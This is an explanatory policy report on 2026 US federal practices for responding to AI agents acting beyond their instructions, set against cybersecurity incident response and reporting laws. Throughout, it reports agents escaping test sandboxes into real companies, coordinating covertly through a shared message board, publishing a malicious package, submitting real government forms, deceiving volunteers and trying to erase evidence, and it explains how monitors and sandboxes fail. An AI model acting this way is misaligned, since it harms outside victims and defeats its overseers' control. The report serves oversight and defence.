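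|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Limit access to what the task needs | PR.AA-05 | Access permissions |
| 1.2 Use single-use infrastructure and restrict communication between agents | PR.IR-01 | Protecting networks from unauthorized use |
| 1.3 Tell agents their task and its limits | None | |
| 1.4 Restrict persistence and unauthorized communication | ID.RA-05, PR.IR-01 | Assessing risk; protecting networks |
| 1.5 Allow only approved network destinations | PR.IR-01 | Protecting networks |
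| 1.6 Write a policy of planned responses | None; cites SP 800-61r3 | |
| 1.7 Build ways to stop an agent quickly | RS.MI-01 | Containing incidents |
| 1.8 Expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses | ID.RA-05, ID.RA-06 | Assessing risk; planning responses to it |
| 1.9 Test the controls with people and AI | ID.IM-02 | Learning from tests and exercises |
| 1.10 Follow good engineering practices | PR.DS-01, PR.PS-06 | Protecting stored data; developing software securely |

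A recommendation with a CSF code can still be new, because the CSF outcomes are broad enough to cover many things that nobody had in mind when NIST wrote them. Item 1.4, for example, has two codes even though it singles out model weights, which the framework never mentions.

### Practice 1: technical controls

Least privilege and allowlists are decades old. An allowlist blocks a machine from contacting any destination not on the list, which is stricter than blocking only addresses known to be dangerous. A company's firewall mostly keeps outsiders out, but the main danger with agents comes from inside, so a sandbox also has to stop the agent from getting out.

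Malware analysis is a close precedent, because analysts run malicious programs in closed environments to see what they do. An agent is harder to confine in one respect, because it may need files, tools and some network access to do its job. The operator has to check each of these for mistakes.

Security teams have also long divided networks into segments so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the others. In item 1.2, NIST, NSA and CISA apply this idea to messages between agents, to prevent "unauthorized coordination". OpenAI's agents got around their separation through a shared software service, so an operator has to look for places where one agent can leave something for another to read, even if neither can break into the other's machine.

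The term "persistence", in item 1.4, also comes from the study of intruders, who often install something that lets them return after a restart. The special attention to model weights is new. Companies already protect weights from thieves because training a model is expensive. In a control incident, the weights also matter because whoever has a copy and suitable computers can run the model, and ending an agent's process does not stop a second copy running elsewhere.

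An unmonitored copy could also run on the developer's own computers, without any weights leaving the company. Copying the weights to another company would be easier to notice, because the files for a leading model are very large and take time to send.

The agencies put item 1.7 under Prepare, although its code comes from the Respond function, because someone has to build the means of stopping an agent before anyone needs it. Item 1.6 adds a policy that sets out responses to particular scenarios and software that enforces it automatically. For example, an operator could decide that any attempt to contact an unapproved address will freeze the run and alert an engineer. Ordinary security teams use similar automation against malware, but they have to be careful, since cutting off the wrong machine may stop a hospital or a factory. A developer can usually freeze a test without interrupting anyone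 else's work, so the trigger can be more sensitive.

Testing the controls before use, under item 1.9, comes from penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its systems. The ban on AI testers where a stray action could harm critical systems is new. An AI system playing the attacker could exceed its task and cause the kind of incident the safeguards are meant to prevent. The agencies list red-teaming of critical systems as an area for future work. For now, that leaves operators of such systems with human testers, who may be slow and expensive but are less likely to try thousands of actions in a night.

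### A capable opponent without hostile intent

Security engineers usually plan for a skilled, persistent adversary who will eventually find their mistakes. The agencies keep that assumption in item 1.8, where they expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses "frequently". Under the item's two risk codes, an operator should treat its own agent much like an outside threat when deciding which weaknesses to fix.

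In item 1.3, the agencies take a very different view of the agent. They want operators to give it clear instructions about its task and any "rules of engagement". A hostile hacker would probably ignore a list of systems to leave alone, but an agent may follow one, because it has no settled aim of harming anyone and often does what its instructions require. Google's Gemini and one of Anthropic's models both stopped after they identified their targets as real companies.

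The phrase "rules of engagement" is familiar from penetration testing, where the client and the testers agree in advance on what the testers may attack. The rules' accuracy matters as much as their clarity. For example, Anthropic mistakenly assured Claude that it was in a closed simulation, and one model used this in part to justify publishing a malicious package.

The agencies thus assume that an agent may be as capable as an attacker, without assuming that it is hostile. Clear instructions reduce how often an agent goes out of bounds, but an operator who relied on them alone would be trusting the agent too much. Technical barriers limit the damage when an agent does go out of bounds.

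Companies already apply part of this thinking to their employees, who may exceed their access through carelessness or zeal. The distinction between accidents and attacks is also familiar in AI. In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, separates intentional AI incidents, such as planted backdoors, from unintentional ones, which include user error and "unauthorized decisions."

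The operator also controls conditions that defenders normally can't. Nelson and colleagues point out that organizations don't directly control their adversaries' methods and can't be sure when the next incident will come. An AI developer, by contrast, chooses the agent's tools, its task and when it starts. The developer can run a risky test when experienced staff are awake, and postpone it if the monitoring isn't working.

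### Practice 2: people and procedures

Setting criteria in advance and running drills, as practice 2 recommends, are standard in cybersecurity incident response. The codes for item 2.1 cover planning responses to risk and prioritizing incidents, both routine for response teams. But a team that ranks incidents only by damage to its own systems would give low priority to an incident in which an agent harms a third party without affecting the developer's network.

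Many companies have a plan they could adapt. In the opinion piece *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh (2026), a data and cybersecurity lawyer, observes that organizations have tested their response plans through exercises and real attacks, but that few have updated them for AI incidents. Saul (2026), who runs Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, told NIST that an organization should prepare by cataloging the accounts and keys that software uses, tracing where its data goes, recording how its AI systems fail, and working out which parts it can isolate without stopping the business. Saul believes that teams respond well less because they are fast than because they did this dull work beforehand.

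CISA had already held drills for AI incidents, but it defined those incidents more narrowly. According to SecurityWeek, CISA's first exercise brought more than 50 AI experts to a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. It covered incidents that endangered an AI system, other systems that the AI system enabled or created, or information stored on any of them. The incident also had to disrupt the AI system's behavior enough that someone needed to intervene. An agent that breaks into an unrelated company while working smoothly would fit that definition poorly.

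CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* describes a second exercise, which tested a draft of the agency's playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure organizations. Developers could keep the format of these drills but change the opening. A ransomware drill might start with locked files and a ransom demand. A better start for a control incident drill would be a phone call from a stranger whose server is under attack, while all the developer's own systems appear healthy.

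Item 2.3 would give that stranger someone to call. The 2012 guide, as reproduced by Saylor Academy, already included ways for people to report suspected incidents, at least one of them anonymous. An anonymous channel could also help inside an AI developer, for instance if an engineer thinks managers have dismissed a warning too quickly.

Outside auditors are common in cybersecurity, but item 2.4 requires an unusual mix of skills. A firm that is good at finding open network connections may know little about how an agent behaves when it can't finish its task, while an AI research group may understand that behavior but know little about network security. The dispute over METR and Redwood Research is therefore partly a false choice, because a developer could hire a security firm to test the sandbox and a research group to study the agent's records.

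Executives also already have a role in serious cyber incidents, since someone has to decide whether to shut down an important service. Johnson reports that the agencies extend that role to pausing and restarting AI projects, once executives know the risks. OpenAI's leaders let the tests resume in July without understanding what the agents' message board meant, so involving executives helps only if someone explains the risks to them.

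### Practices 3 and 4: watching the agent and checking the monitors

Practice 3, monitoring for unexpected activity, requires knowing what activity is normal. Security teams often record normal behavior as a baseline and look for departures from it. For example, an accounts clerk who normally logs in from one office during the day would attract attention by downloading a whole database at night. *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reports that companies have difficulty establishing baselines for agents, which makes the agents harder to secure.

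One reason the NSA and CISA give for why control incidents need more than established security practice is that agents are nondeterministic. An agent may solve the same problem differently each time, so an unfamiliar command may mean trouble, or only that the agent has found a better method. Comparing each action with the agent's task will often be more useful than comparing it with the agent's earlier actions.

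The operator has better evidence for this than a conventional security team, because it can read the agent's instructions, the commands it ran and often the reasoning it wrote down. A team investigating an intruder usually sees only traces on the network and the affected machines. But the written record can mislead, as some of the transcripts from OpenAI's agents did, so a monitor also needs evidence from the machine itself.

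Monitoring is also harder when incidents are rare, because false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose a monitor catches every break-in but also raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless runs. In the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, it would have flagged about 1,416, of which six were real break-ins. Someone would have had to examine roughly 235 harmless runs for each real case. In AISI's exercise, where 10 of 122 runs had unsanctioned actions, the same monitor would have raised only about one false alarm. The error rates are invented, but the example shows why developers with huge numbers of runs use AI to review them first.

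Johnson reports that the agencies also recommend outside monitoring tools to catch models using tools or privileges they should not have. Security experts say the summer's test environments lacked these tools and adequate technical controls. Experts also told Johnson that combining human oversight, technical controls and AI systems works best. A network rule will always block an unapproved address, for example, but it can't detect whether an agent's plan is sensible.

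Practice 4 is to validate and secure the monitors. Intruders have always had reasons to tamper with logs, so security teams send copies to separate machines and test whether their alarms go off. The same precautions apply to agents, but an agent's task may require broad access to the environment where the monitor runs. The monitor may also be an AI model, which makes its mistakes harder to predict than those of a fixed rule.

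A developer can test its monitors with harmless staged events. Before a run, for instance, a program could try to connect to an outside address that the sandbox should block. If the connection succeeds, the run does not start. If it fails but no alert appears, the monitor needs repair. This check would probably have revealed the open internet connections in Irregular's test environment. It would have been less useful to AISI, which had deliberately allowed internet access and needed to detect misuse of a permitted connection.

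### Practices 5 and 6: evidence and shutdown

Handling evidence and storing it securely were standard parts of the 2012 guide. Investigators normally copy disks and logs and record who has had access to them, in case they are needed in court. For an agent, useful evidence also includes the model version, its settings, the tools the agent had, everything it wrote, and its exact instructions, which are needed to show that an action was uninstructed.

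Investigators may be unable to reproduce the event by running the agent again, because it might behave differently. This makes the original record more valuable. In July, Anthropic could still find its April break-ins in old records, but when OpenAI repaired its shared service, the repair wiped the agents' message board and destroyed evidence.

This practice is also in tension with practice 1. Single-use machines prevent an agent from leaving anything behind, but deleting them also deletes any evidence on them. To follow both practices, an operator has to send the records to separate storage while the agent is running. After the May workshop, NIST listed monitoring and evidence collection among its further activities, so more detailed advice may follow.

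In the October 2026 practices, the NSA and CISA list evidence gathering before shutdown, whereas the 2012 guide put the choice of a containment strategy first. The difference may mean little, since the agencies intend organizations to apply the practices continuously. If an agent is copying a stranger's files, stopping it is more urgent than making a perfect record. A developer that has set up automatic recording in advance can avoid choosing between the two.

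Practice 6, mitigating and shutting down undesired activity, covers what responders usually call containment. In an ordinary attack, responders sometimes wait and watch an intruder to learn how far the intrusion has spread, because an intruder who notices them may hide or destroy data. A developer has less reason to wait, because it has the agent's records, can pause the process and doesn't need to discover who is behind the activity.

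Stopping a process may not end the incident, though. Passwords that the agent obtained still work, malicious software it published may continue to spread, and other agents may be doing the same thing. AISI was wise to stop every run, because later agents had already used messages that an earlier one had left in public. Responders therefore have to search for what an agent left behind, as they would for an intruder's hidden tools, but the next to use it may be another of the company's own agents.

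### Practice 7: restarting the agent

After a conventional attack, recovery means restoring systems from clean copies, fixing the weakness and changing the passwords. The agencies include clean copies among the established preparations. Defenders take these steps on the assumption that the intruder is gone. But under practice 7, an operator verifies and strengthens containment before "resuming SI agent activity", which often means giving the same agent access again.

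Eradication is the clearest break with cybersecurity incident response. A developer can't remove the source of the incident if the source is the model it wants to finish training. It can retrain the model, but it may not know whether that removed the behavior or only made it rarer. Proving that the barriers hold is more achievable. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board soon after the July restart.

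OpenAI has since proposed a stricter rule for itself. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any leading-edge training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Practice 7 concerns restarting an agent, while this rule would apply even if nothing had gone wrong. OpenAI hopes the documents will eventually become "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. It admits that making them equally rigorous for AI will be difficult, so this is still an aim rather than an established check on a restart.

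### One invented incident from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new agent can speed up a weather-forecasting program. It plans to run 60 copies of the agent overnight, each on its own temporary machine.

**Prepare.** The developer gives each copy of the agent access to the program and to one folder of sample data on a commercial storage service, and tells the copies to use no other data. If a copy uses other data, software will freeze it and call an engineer. Staff have rehearsed this with a fictional case. But the person who sets up the allowlist approves the entire storage service instead of the single folder, and the sandbox test misses the mistake because it covers only addresses outside the service.

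Most of this preparation would be familiar to any careful company, but a team preparing for hackers would not have instructions to AI agents or a plan for freezing one.

At 2:14 a.m., one agent looks for more data to test its changes. It gets into a university's private folder on the same storage service and copies 400 files. The network gateway allows the traffic because the service is on the approved list. A separate monitor detects the problem by comparing the download with the task and finding that the agent already had all the data it needed. The monitor raises an alert, and the software freezes the copy within seconds.

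To respond, the engineer on call has to triage the incident, one of the steps the NSA expects the guidance to prepare organizations for. She does not yet know whether the agent acted on its own or someone hid instructions in the sample data, so she treats both as possible. She checks that the agents' records are safe in separate storage and stops the other 59 copies at 2:50.

By morning, her colleagues have found no hidden instructions, but they have learned that two more copies entered the university's folder without setting off the alarm. The team cancels every password the agents could have used, locks the copied files away from other agents, and then calls the university, which had noticed nothing. A team dealing with an outside hacker would also have cancelled passwords and saved records, but it could not have compared 60 versions of the intruder's work or read the instructions behind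 them.

In the recovery phase, the developer narrows the allowlist to the one folder and repairs the monitor, which had missed two out of three downloads. Human testers confirm that the agent can no longer reach the neighboring folders. The team also adds an automatic check before each run that tries to open a dummy folder elsewhere on the service and cancels the run if the folder opens.

The executive in charge receives a short account of what happened, what the team has fixed and what remains uncertain, including whether the agent will look for extra data again. She allows five copies to restart the next afternoon, with two engineers watching, and waits to see the results before deciding on the other 55.

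## Does anyone have to follow the practices or report an incident?

The October practices are voluntary, and no federal law requires a private AI developer to report a control incident as such. Some companies already have to report cybersecurity incidents, and a 2022 law will require many more to do so once CISA finishes the rule that implements it. These duties fall mainly on the organization whose systems are damaged. If an agent breaks into a hospital, the hospital is more likely than the agent's operator to have to report it to the government.

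### Telling victims, the government and the public

An operator that follows practices 8 to 10 coordinates with affected parties, notifies the government and shares information publicly. NIST, NSA and CISA say an incident's severity may determine whether some practices apply. Without an official severity score, a developer has to judge for itself whether a small escape justifies notifying the government.

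Developers were slow to tell some of these audiences about the summer's cases, including Google's break-ins and the Medicare portal. Some delay in publishing can be reasonable, because a detailed public account might show other intruders a security hole that the victim hasn't fixed. But the victim needs to know immediately which passwords to change.

The guidance encourages AI labs to brief NIST and the NSA, according to *Clarifying Legal Protection for AI Agent Incident Reports*, a policy brief from the Orion Policy Institute (Schlangen, 2026). Both agencies could use the information, but neither is the obvious one to contact first while an agent is running uncontrolled in someone's network, because only CISA sends responders to victims.

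Federal responders have traditionally left it to the affected organization to inform other companies and the public. Even if a developer reports an incident to an agency, the agency may not tell the owner of the breached server.

### An escape that harms nobody outside

Suppose an agent escapes its sandbox, reaches another of the developer's test machines and switches off a monitor there. It goes no further, and no outsider notices. This is a control incident under the October definition, but most other federal arrangements don't fit it well.

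| Arrangement | Is it binding? | Does this escape count? |
|---|---|---|
| October practices | No | Yes, though its severity may affect which practices apply |
| CISA's online form | Only federal civilian agencies have to report | The developer may report it, but the form's categories suit attacks better |
| 2022 reporting law | Not until CISA's rule takes effect | Probably not, unless the law covers the developer and the damage to its systems was substantial |
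| 2015 information-sharing law | No; it protects companies that choose to share | Details of the flaw the agent used may qualify for protection; the rest is doubtful |
| White House Accord | No | The deadlines announced in December concern safety teams, auditors and controls |

### CISA's incident form

CISA announced a revised version of its online form for reporting cyber incidents on 9 November 2026. The agency wants to recognize when attacks on different organizations belong to the same campaign, according to *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026). An organization now indicates whether the incident involved malware, attempts to trick people, hacking techniques or an insider threat. It describes what it observed using terms from the MITRE ATT&CK catalog, so that CISA can compare reports. The official estimate is 30 minutes per report, including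 the time to gather the information. Signing in is optional, but it lets people save a draft and follow up with CISA later.

Only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA, as Mascellino notes. Other organizations can report voluntarily, and a federal program for critical infrastructure information can protect what they submit from public disclosure.

A company that finds a stray agent on its server could fill in the form fairly easily, since the agent will have used hacking techniques. The agent's operator would find it harder because none of the four categories describes an agent acting without instructions. "Insider threat" comes closest for an escape within the developer's own network, but security teams normally use that term for employees and contractors.

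Comparing reports could still help expose a control incident. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. If all three had reported what they saw, CISA might have noticed a common source months before Google confirmed anything. But the companies would first have had to notice the break-ins, and some of the summer's victims did not notice theirs.

### The 2022 reporting law

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. The act will require a covered organization to report a qualifying incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and to report a ransom payment within 24 hours.

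These deadlines do not apply yet because they depend on CISA's final rule. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for finalizing it, then missed its own targets of May and September 2026. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino. Many comments on the proposal asked CISA to cover fewer organizations and reduce the burden on them.

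The proposed rule covers larger organizations in 16 critical infrastructure sectors and some organizations of any size, such as certain hospitals. Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks puts the total at about 316,000 organizations, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026). AI is not one of the sectors, but a large AI developer might still come under the law through the information technology sector or its defense contracts, depending on the final rule.

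Even a covered developer might not have to report what its agent did. CIRCIA applies to substantial incidents that an organization itself experiences. It excludes danger that was only imminent, so it leaves out most near-misses and probably the harmless escape described above. If a developer's agent broke into a covered hospital and did substantial damage, the hospital would have 72 hours to report it. The developer would hold the records that explain the break-in, but it would probably have no deadline, because its own systems were working normally.

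The proposed rule would also require covered organizations to keep logs and other evidence about a reported incident for two years. In return, the law protects their reports from public records requests and from use as evidence in enforcement actions. Balonis warns that this protection doesn't cover the incident itself or answers that CISA obtains by subpoena.

Narrower duties already exist. Current reporting laws apply either to publicly traded companies or to particular sectors, as Zack Finstad of the technology company Logically told Poireault. A standard clause in Pentagon contracts also requires contractors to report cyber incidents and protect sensitive unclassified information. The clause may bind AI developers that have such contracts, but it would probably not cover an escape that did not involve defense information.

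States have added their own rules. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The law defines these largely by deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so the escape would probably not qualify unless it pointed to a danger on that scale.

### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 legally protects companies that choose to share information about cyber threats with one another or with the government, but it does not require anyone to report anything. The act is often called CISA 2015, so it is easily confused with the agency CISA, which a different law created in 2018.

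The law was in force on 8 December 2026 but due to expire three days later. Congress has repeatedly extended it for short periods, most recently in September, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. On 8 December the House introduced a spending bill that would extend it again. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, reports that the law has lapsed a handful of times in two years.

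A longer renewal has wide support. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, the Trump administration has repeatedly called for one, and banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last through 2035. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, the outgoing chair of the Senate's homeland security committee. He insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Business groups have tried to get the renewal into the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes (Starks (2026) calls it "must-pass" in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

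Even while in force, the law does not clearly protect a report about a company's own agent. Schlangen explains that protection depends largely on what the report describes and which agency receives it first.

The law protects "cyber threat indicators", which include technical details of a vulnerability or of a method for defeating a security control. If an agent escaped through an unknown flaw in widely used software, a description of that flaw would probably qualify. The agent's instructions and written reasoning are much less likely to qualify, although they may be the best evidence of why it acted that way. Some of the other indicators cover only "malicious" activity, such as malicious reconnaissance, and an agent looking for the answers to a test may not have been malicious.

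The choice of agency matters because the protection against lawsuits generally covers information that a company sends to the government through the Department of Homeland Security's channel, which CISA operates. A developer that went straight to NIST and the NSA could lose that protection, so sharing the technical details with CISA first and briefing the other two afterwards would probably be safer. The protection covers only the act of sharing, so a company whose database an agent had copied could still sue over the copying.

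Schlangen cites, as an example of the problem, an Anthropic agent that submitted 20 spurious visa applications through the State Department's public website in May and August 2026. The agent's task was to fill out a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load properly or closed, the agent went to the real website and submitted the form there. A State Department official said that nobody had processed the applications and that the agent had not compromised any system.

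This looks like a control incident, because the agent left its practice environment and dealt with a real government office. But the agent used a public form in the ordinary way, so there may be no threat indicator to protect. Anthropic told the government about these and other incidents anyway. The White House's Super Intelligence Force then described them as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. Another developer with an embarrassing but harmless incident might read that and decide not to report it.

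### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for some of them, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

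There is no known formal link between these deadlines and the October practices. The agencies don't mention the Accord in their introduction to the practices, nor does the NSA in its press release. But the Accord and the practices overlap in substance. Under item 2.4, developers should work with independent external auditors, and practice 1 is already a list of internal controls. Whoever writes the January standards could borrow from that list, and an auditor could use the practices as a checklist.

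The Accord commits companies more firmly than the practices do, because named companies have accepted specific deadlines. A company that missed one would break a promise to the White House, but not necessarily a law. It might still hesitate to miss one, because the administration used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

However, the list of six companies omits Irregular, which supplied the test environments behind the Anthropic, Meta and Google break-ins. An audit of a developer's own computers could miss a mistake at an outside testing firm unless the auditor also examined that firm's work.

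### Are victims left exposed?

In an opinion piece on 3 December, Parnes complained that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Practice 8 does cover coordinating with victims, though, and item 2.3 gives outsiders a way to report incidents to the developer.

A reporting channel helps victims only if they know or suspect whose agent affected them. Hugging Face could not identify its intruder at first, and the DseWiki moderator had no reason to contact an AI company. Practice 8 has a similar limit, because an operator can't coordinate with victims it hasn't discovered.

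Once the operator does know, practice 8 could help the victim a great deal. The operator can tell the victim which machines the agent reached, what it copied and whether it left anything behind. Otherwise, the victim would have to work this out from its own logs, which may be incomplete. But the practice is voluntary, so the victim can't insist on seeing the agent's records without going to court.

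Victims can follow NIST's existing guide to incident response and ask CISA for assistance, as they would after a criminal attack, so the criticism is weaker if it means that they have no help at all. But they lack a reliable way to learn that the intruder was somebody's test agent, and they have no right to the evidence if they find out.

### Proposals to investigate incidents and protect reports

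A bill in Congress would create a federal body to investigate AI-driven hacks. Johnson links to CyberScoop's coverage of the bill when he describes the dispute over outside testers such as METR. A federal investigator could ease that dispute, especially if it could demand records from both the developer and the victim.

The Cyber Safety Review Board is a recent precedent for such a body. This panel of officials and private experts began examining major cyber incidents in 2022, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. The board could not compel companies to give evidence, and a new body without that power would still depend on developers' voluntary cooperation.

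Congress has also heard broader calls for action. Leiserson (2026), president of the Center for Advancing Cybersecurity at the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, told two House Oversight subcommittees that lawmakers need to strengthen the country's institutions. The testimony, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, supported this argument with three recent cyber incidents and a technology outage.

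Schlangen's proposal is more modest and would not need a new law. Schlangen wants the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice, which write the guidance on the 2015 information-sharing law, to add examples involving AI agents. These would help developers see which details qualify for protection and how to share them with NIST and the NSA without losing that protection. The examples could settle doubtful cases, but they couldn't extend the law to information it doesn't cover, and they would be of little use if the law lapsed.

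Other proposals would make reporting compulsory. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (July 2025) recommends that governments consider mandatory reporting of AI risks and "potential incidents". That wording could cover near-misses as well as break-ins.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a more detailed plan. Before releasing an advanced model, its developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about why the model is safe enough. An incident would be any event that weakens one of those claims. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment and get the information it needed to find the cause.

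This definition handles harmless escapes better than any existing law does. If a developer had claimed that its sandbox would contain an agent, an escape would weaken that claim even if the agent damaged nothing. However, developers would write these cases before releasing a model to the public, and several of the summer's incidents involved models that were still in testing. To cover those incidents, developers would need to make their claims before testing began.

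## Does incident response made for outside attacks suit AI agents acting uninstructed?

Security methods made for outside attacks work well for limiting what an agent acting uninstructed can reach or for repairing the damage it has done. They work less well for detecting that an agent has overstepped its instructions, because the agent may be using access its operator gave it. They also don't explain why the agent acted as it did, which matters to a developer that wants to run the same model again.

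### The case for familiar controls

In September 2026, a month before the practices appeared, security specialists argued that companies could largely manage agent hacking with established controls and policies. Johnson reports that former government cybersecurity leaders blamed the break-ins on companies and regulators that hadn't used the options they knew about. Hartman, the former CISA official, accepted that controls on agents would make them somewhat less capable and slower, but considered this a familiar trade-off in cybersecurity.

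Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, criticized how AI companies' chief executives talk about the danger. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had warned in an essay that, within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents could build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) capable of "taking over the entire internet". Martin called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the agents would break into so many machines, stay on them or escape law enforcement. This is a good objection to the forecast, but it has little bearing on smaller incidents of the kind that had happened, such as an agent copying one company's database.

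Incident responders who have worked with AI also report that much of their experience still applies. Microsoft advises them to keep putting containment first, communicate openly and learn from each incident.

The summer's cases partly support this view. A properly closed network would have prevented the break-ins from Irregular's test environment. It might not have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents got around the barriers between them, but a faster response to the warning signs in May could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

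The UK institute's exercise is harder to attribute to a lack of basic controls. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, points out that the sandbox worked exactly as its designers intended. The agents could do more than anyone had authorized. An engineer can easily block a website, but it is much harder to write a network rule that lets an agent use the site while preventing it from deceiving the volunteers who run it.

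Even a strict allowlist would probably not have prevented the Medicare incident. The government's statistics portal was a sensible place to look for the spending figures, so a careful engineer might well have approved it. A monitored gateway could have shown when the agent stopped requesting statistics and started running commands, but a person or program would have had to recognize that this traffic no longer fitted the task.

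### Containing an agent without controlling it

Containing an agent means keeping it inside a boundary, while controlling it also means getting it to behave as intended there. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) writes for the Institute for Security and Technology that AI labs moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer. But Verma argues that nobody can contain or control what they can't see, and that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do.

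Incident response can't start until someone notices an incident, which is a serious objection to relying on it. Even a rehearsed plan and an excellent shutdown switch are useless while an agent is working unnoticed in someone else's network. Most of the developers needed weeks or months to understand what their agents had done.

Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, also doubts that better sandboxes are enough. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she compares the agents to students who steal an answer key, then look for the surveillance footage of the theft and try to replace it. She calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". Companies can harden their sandboxes, she argues, but agents will be much more capable in six months, and if their motivations haven't changed, they will try their hardest to find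 the remaining holes.

Models are improving fast. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, cites a task in which Claude had to speed up the code for training a small model. Claude made the code three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026.

Still, Cotra's prediction holds only if agents get better at finding security holes faster than developers get better at closing them. Developers can use the same models to search for the holes first. They can also disconnect a test from all other systems, which a hospital can't do with its patient records. A Semafor columnist argues that the hope of countering rogue AI with other AI was tested in the Hugging Face attack and "came up short". But one failure at one company, after staff had missed several warnings, is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

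### What the Japanese institute found missing

The Japanese government's AI Safety Institute published its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* in January 2026, before any of the summer's break-ins. The institute compared conventional incident response with what AI systems need and judged that frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not adequately cover "unobservable decision rationales and uncontrollable abnormal behavior".

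It measures these two gaps with two scales. One is observability, the extent to which responders can follow a system's internal state, its data and the basis for its decisions in real time. Conventional monitoring could rely on logs and alerts because a system's parts stayed fairly fixed, so engineers could decide in advance what to record and what to treat as abnormal. But an AI system may use a different combination of data and outside services each time it runs.

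Controllability is the extent to which responders can limit the effects of the system's behavior to suit the situation. Responders normally isolate a unit such as a server, a program or an account. It is less obvious which unit to isolate when an agent uses several models and outside services.

The institute wants organizations to get better at both seeing the cause of a problem and controlling the system, until they can isolate the smallest faulty part and keep the rest running. A team that sees a problem but can't control it can't stop the damage. If the team has control but can't see the cause, it will tend to shut down too much.

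In one of its invented scenarios, an agent that plans a company's production reads outside reports. Hidden instructions in one report lead it to order a shipment, and the warehouse starts up in the middle of the night. By the time the staff notice, the goods have gone. The model's developer insists that the model is normal, the service provider cites an "unexpected command", and nobody can establish the cause. In the better version, a second AI reads the agent's logs, spots the strange command and has the order blocked while other work continues.

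The October definition would exclude this scenario, because an attacker wrote the instructions. The better version also assumes that the second AI is reliable, which is one of the main points in dispute. But the scenario shows why stopping an agent can harm a business that depends on it. Saul told NIST that Amazon's customers improvise containment during incidents, and that killing an agent "corrupts downstream state", meaning it leaves other systems with faulty or half-finished work. The October practices on shutdown therefore suit developers, who can usually throw away an interrupted test, better than they suit a company whose agent is halfway through paying its suppliers.

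The institute describes the 2025 edition of SP 800-61 using the four phases of the 2012 edition, but the gaps it found don't depend on how the guide divides the work. The institute would keep the guide, and it presents its framework as an extension of existing incident response, much as NIST, NSA and CISA present theirs.

### RAND's plan from 2025

In July 2025, RAND published recommendations on preparing for emergencies in which people lose control of an advanced AI system. It defined loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The October 2026 definition of a control incident is much broader, since an agent can cause one without harming anyone.

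RAND considered firewalls, malware detection and similar safeguards essential but possibly not enough. It warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. Many of its recommendations have counterparts in the October practices.

| RAND's recommendation | Closest match in the October practices |
|---|---|
| Agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it | A shared definition of control incidents; each organization sets its own criteria (2.1) |
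| Establish escalation procedures and hold regular exercises | Severity scoring and drills (2.1 and 2.2) |
| Prepare rapid and flexible containment | Ways to block, contain or terminate an agent (1.7) |
| Protect model weights | Restrictions on channels for copying them (1.4) |
| Consider mandatory reporting to government | Voluntary notification (practice 9) |
| Create disclosure channels and safeguards for whistleblowers at AI developers | Channels for incoming reports (2.3), without legal protection |
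| Track computing resources | No practice of its own |
| Prioritize alignment work and build validated safety cases | No practice of its own |

The agencies name NIST's existing frameworks as their foundation, so the similarities don't show that they borrowed from RAND. Both may have started from the same security advice. Their recommendations are most alike on work that a developer's security team could do. Voluntary guidance could not have created mandatory reporting or legal protection for whistleblowers, but the agencies could have added a practice on alignment or safety cases.

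RAND also complained that the industry had no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The October practices don't provide these thresholds either, and they have no official severity scores yet.

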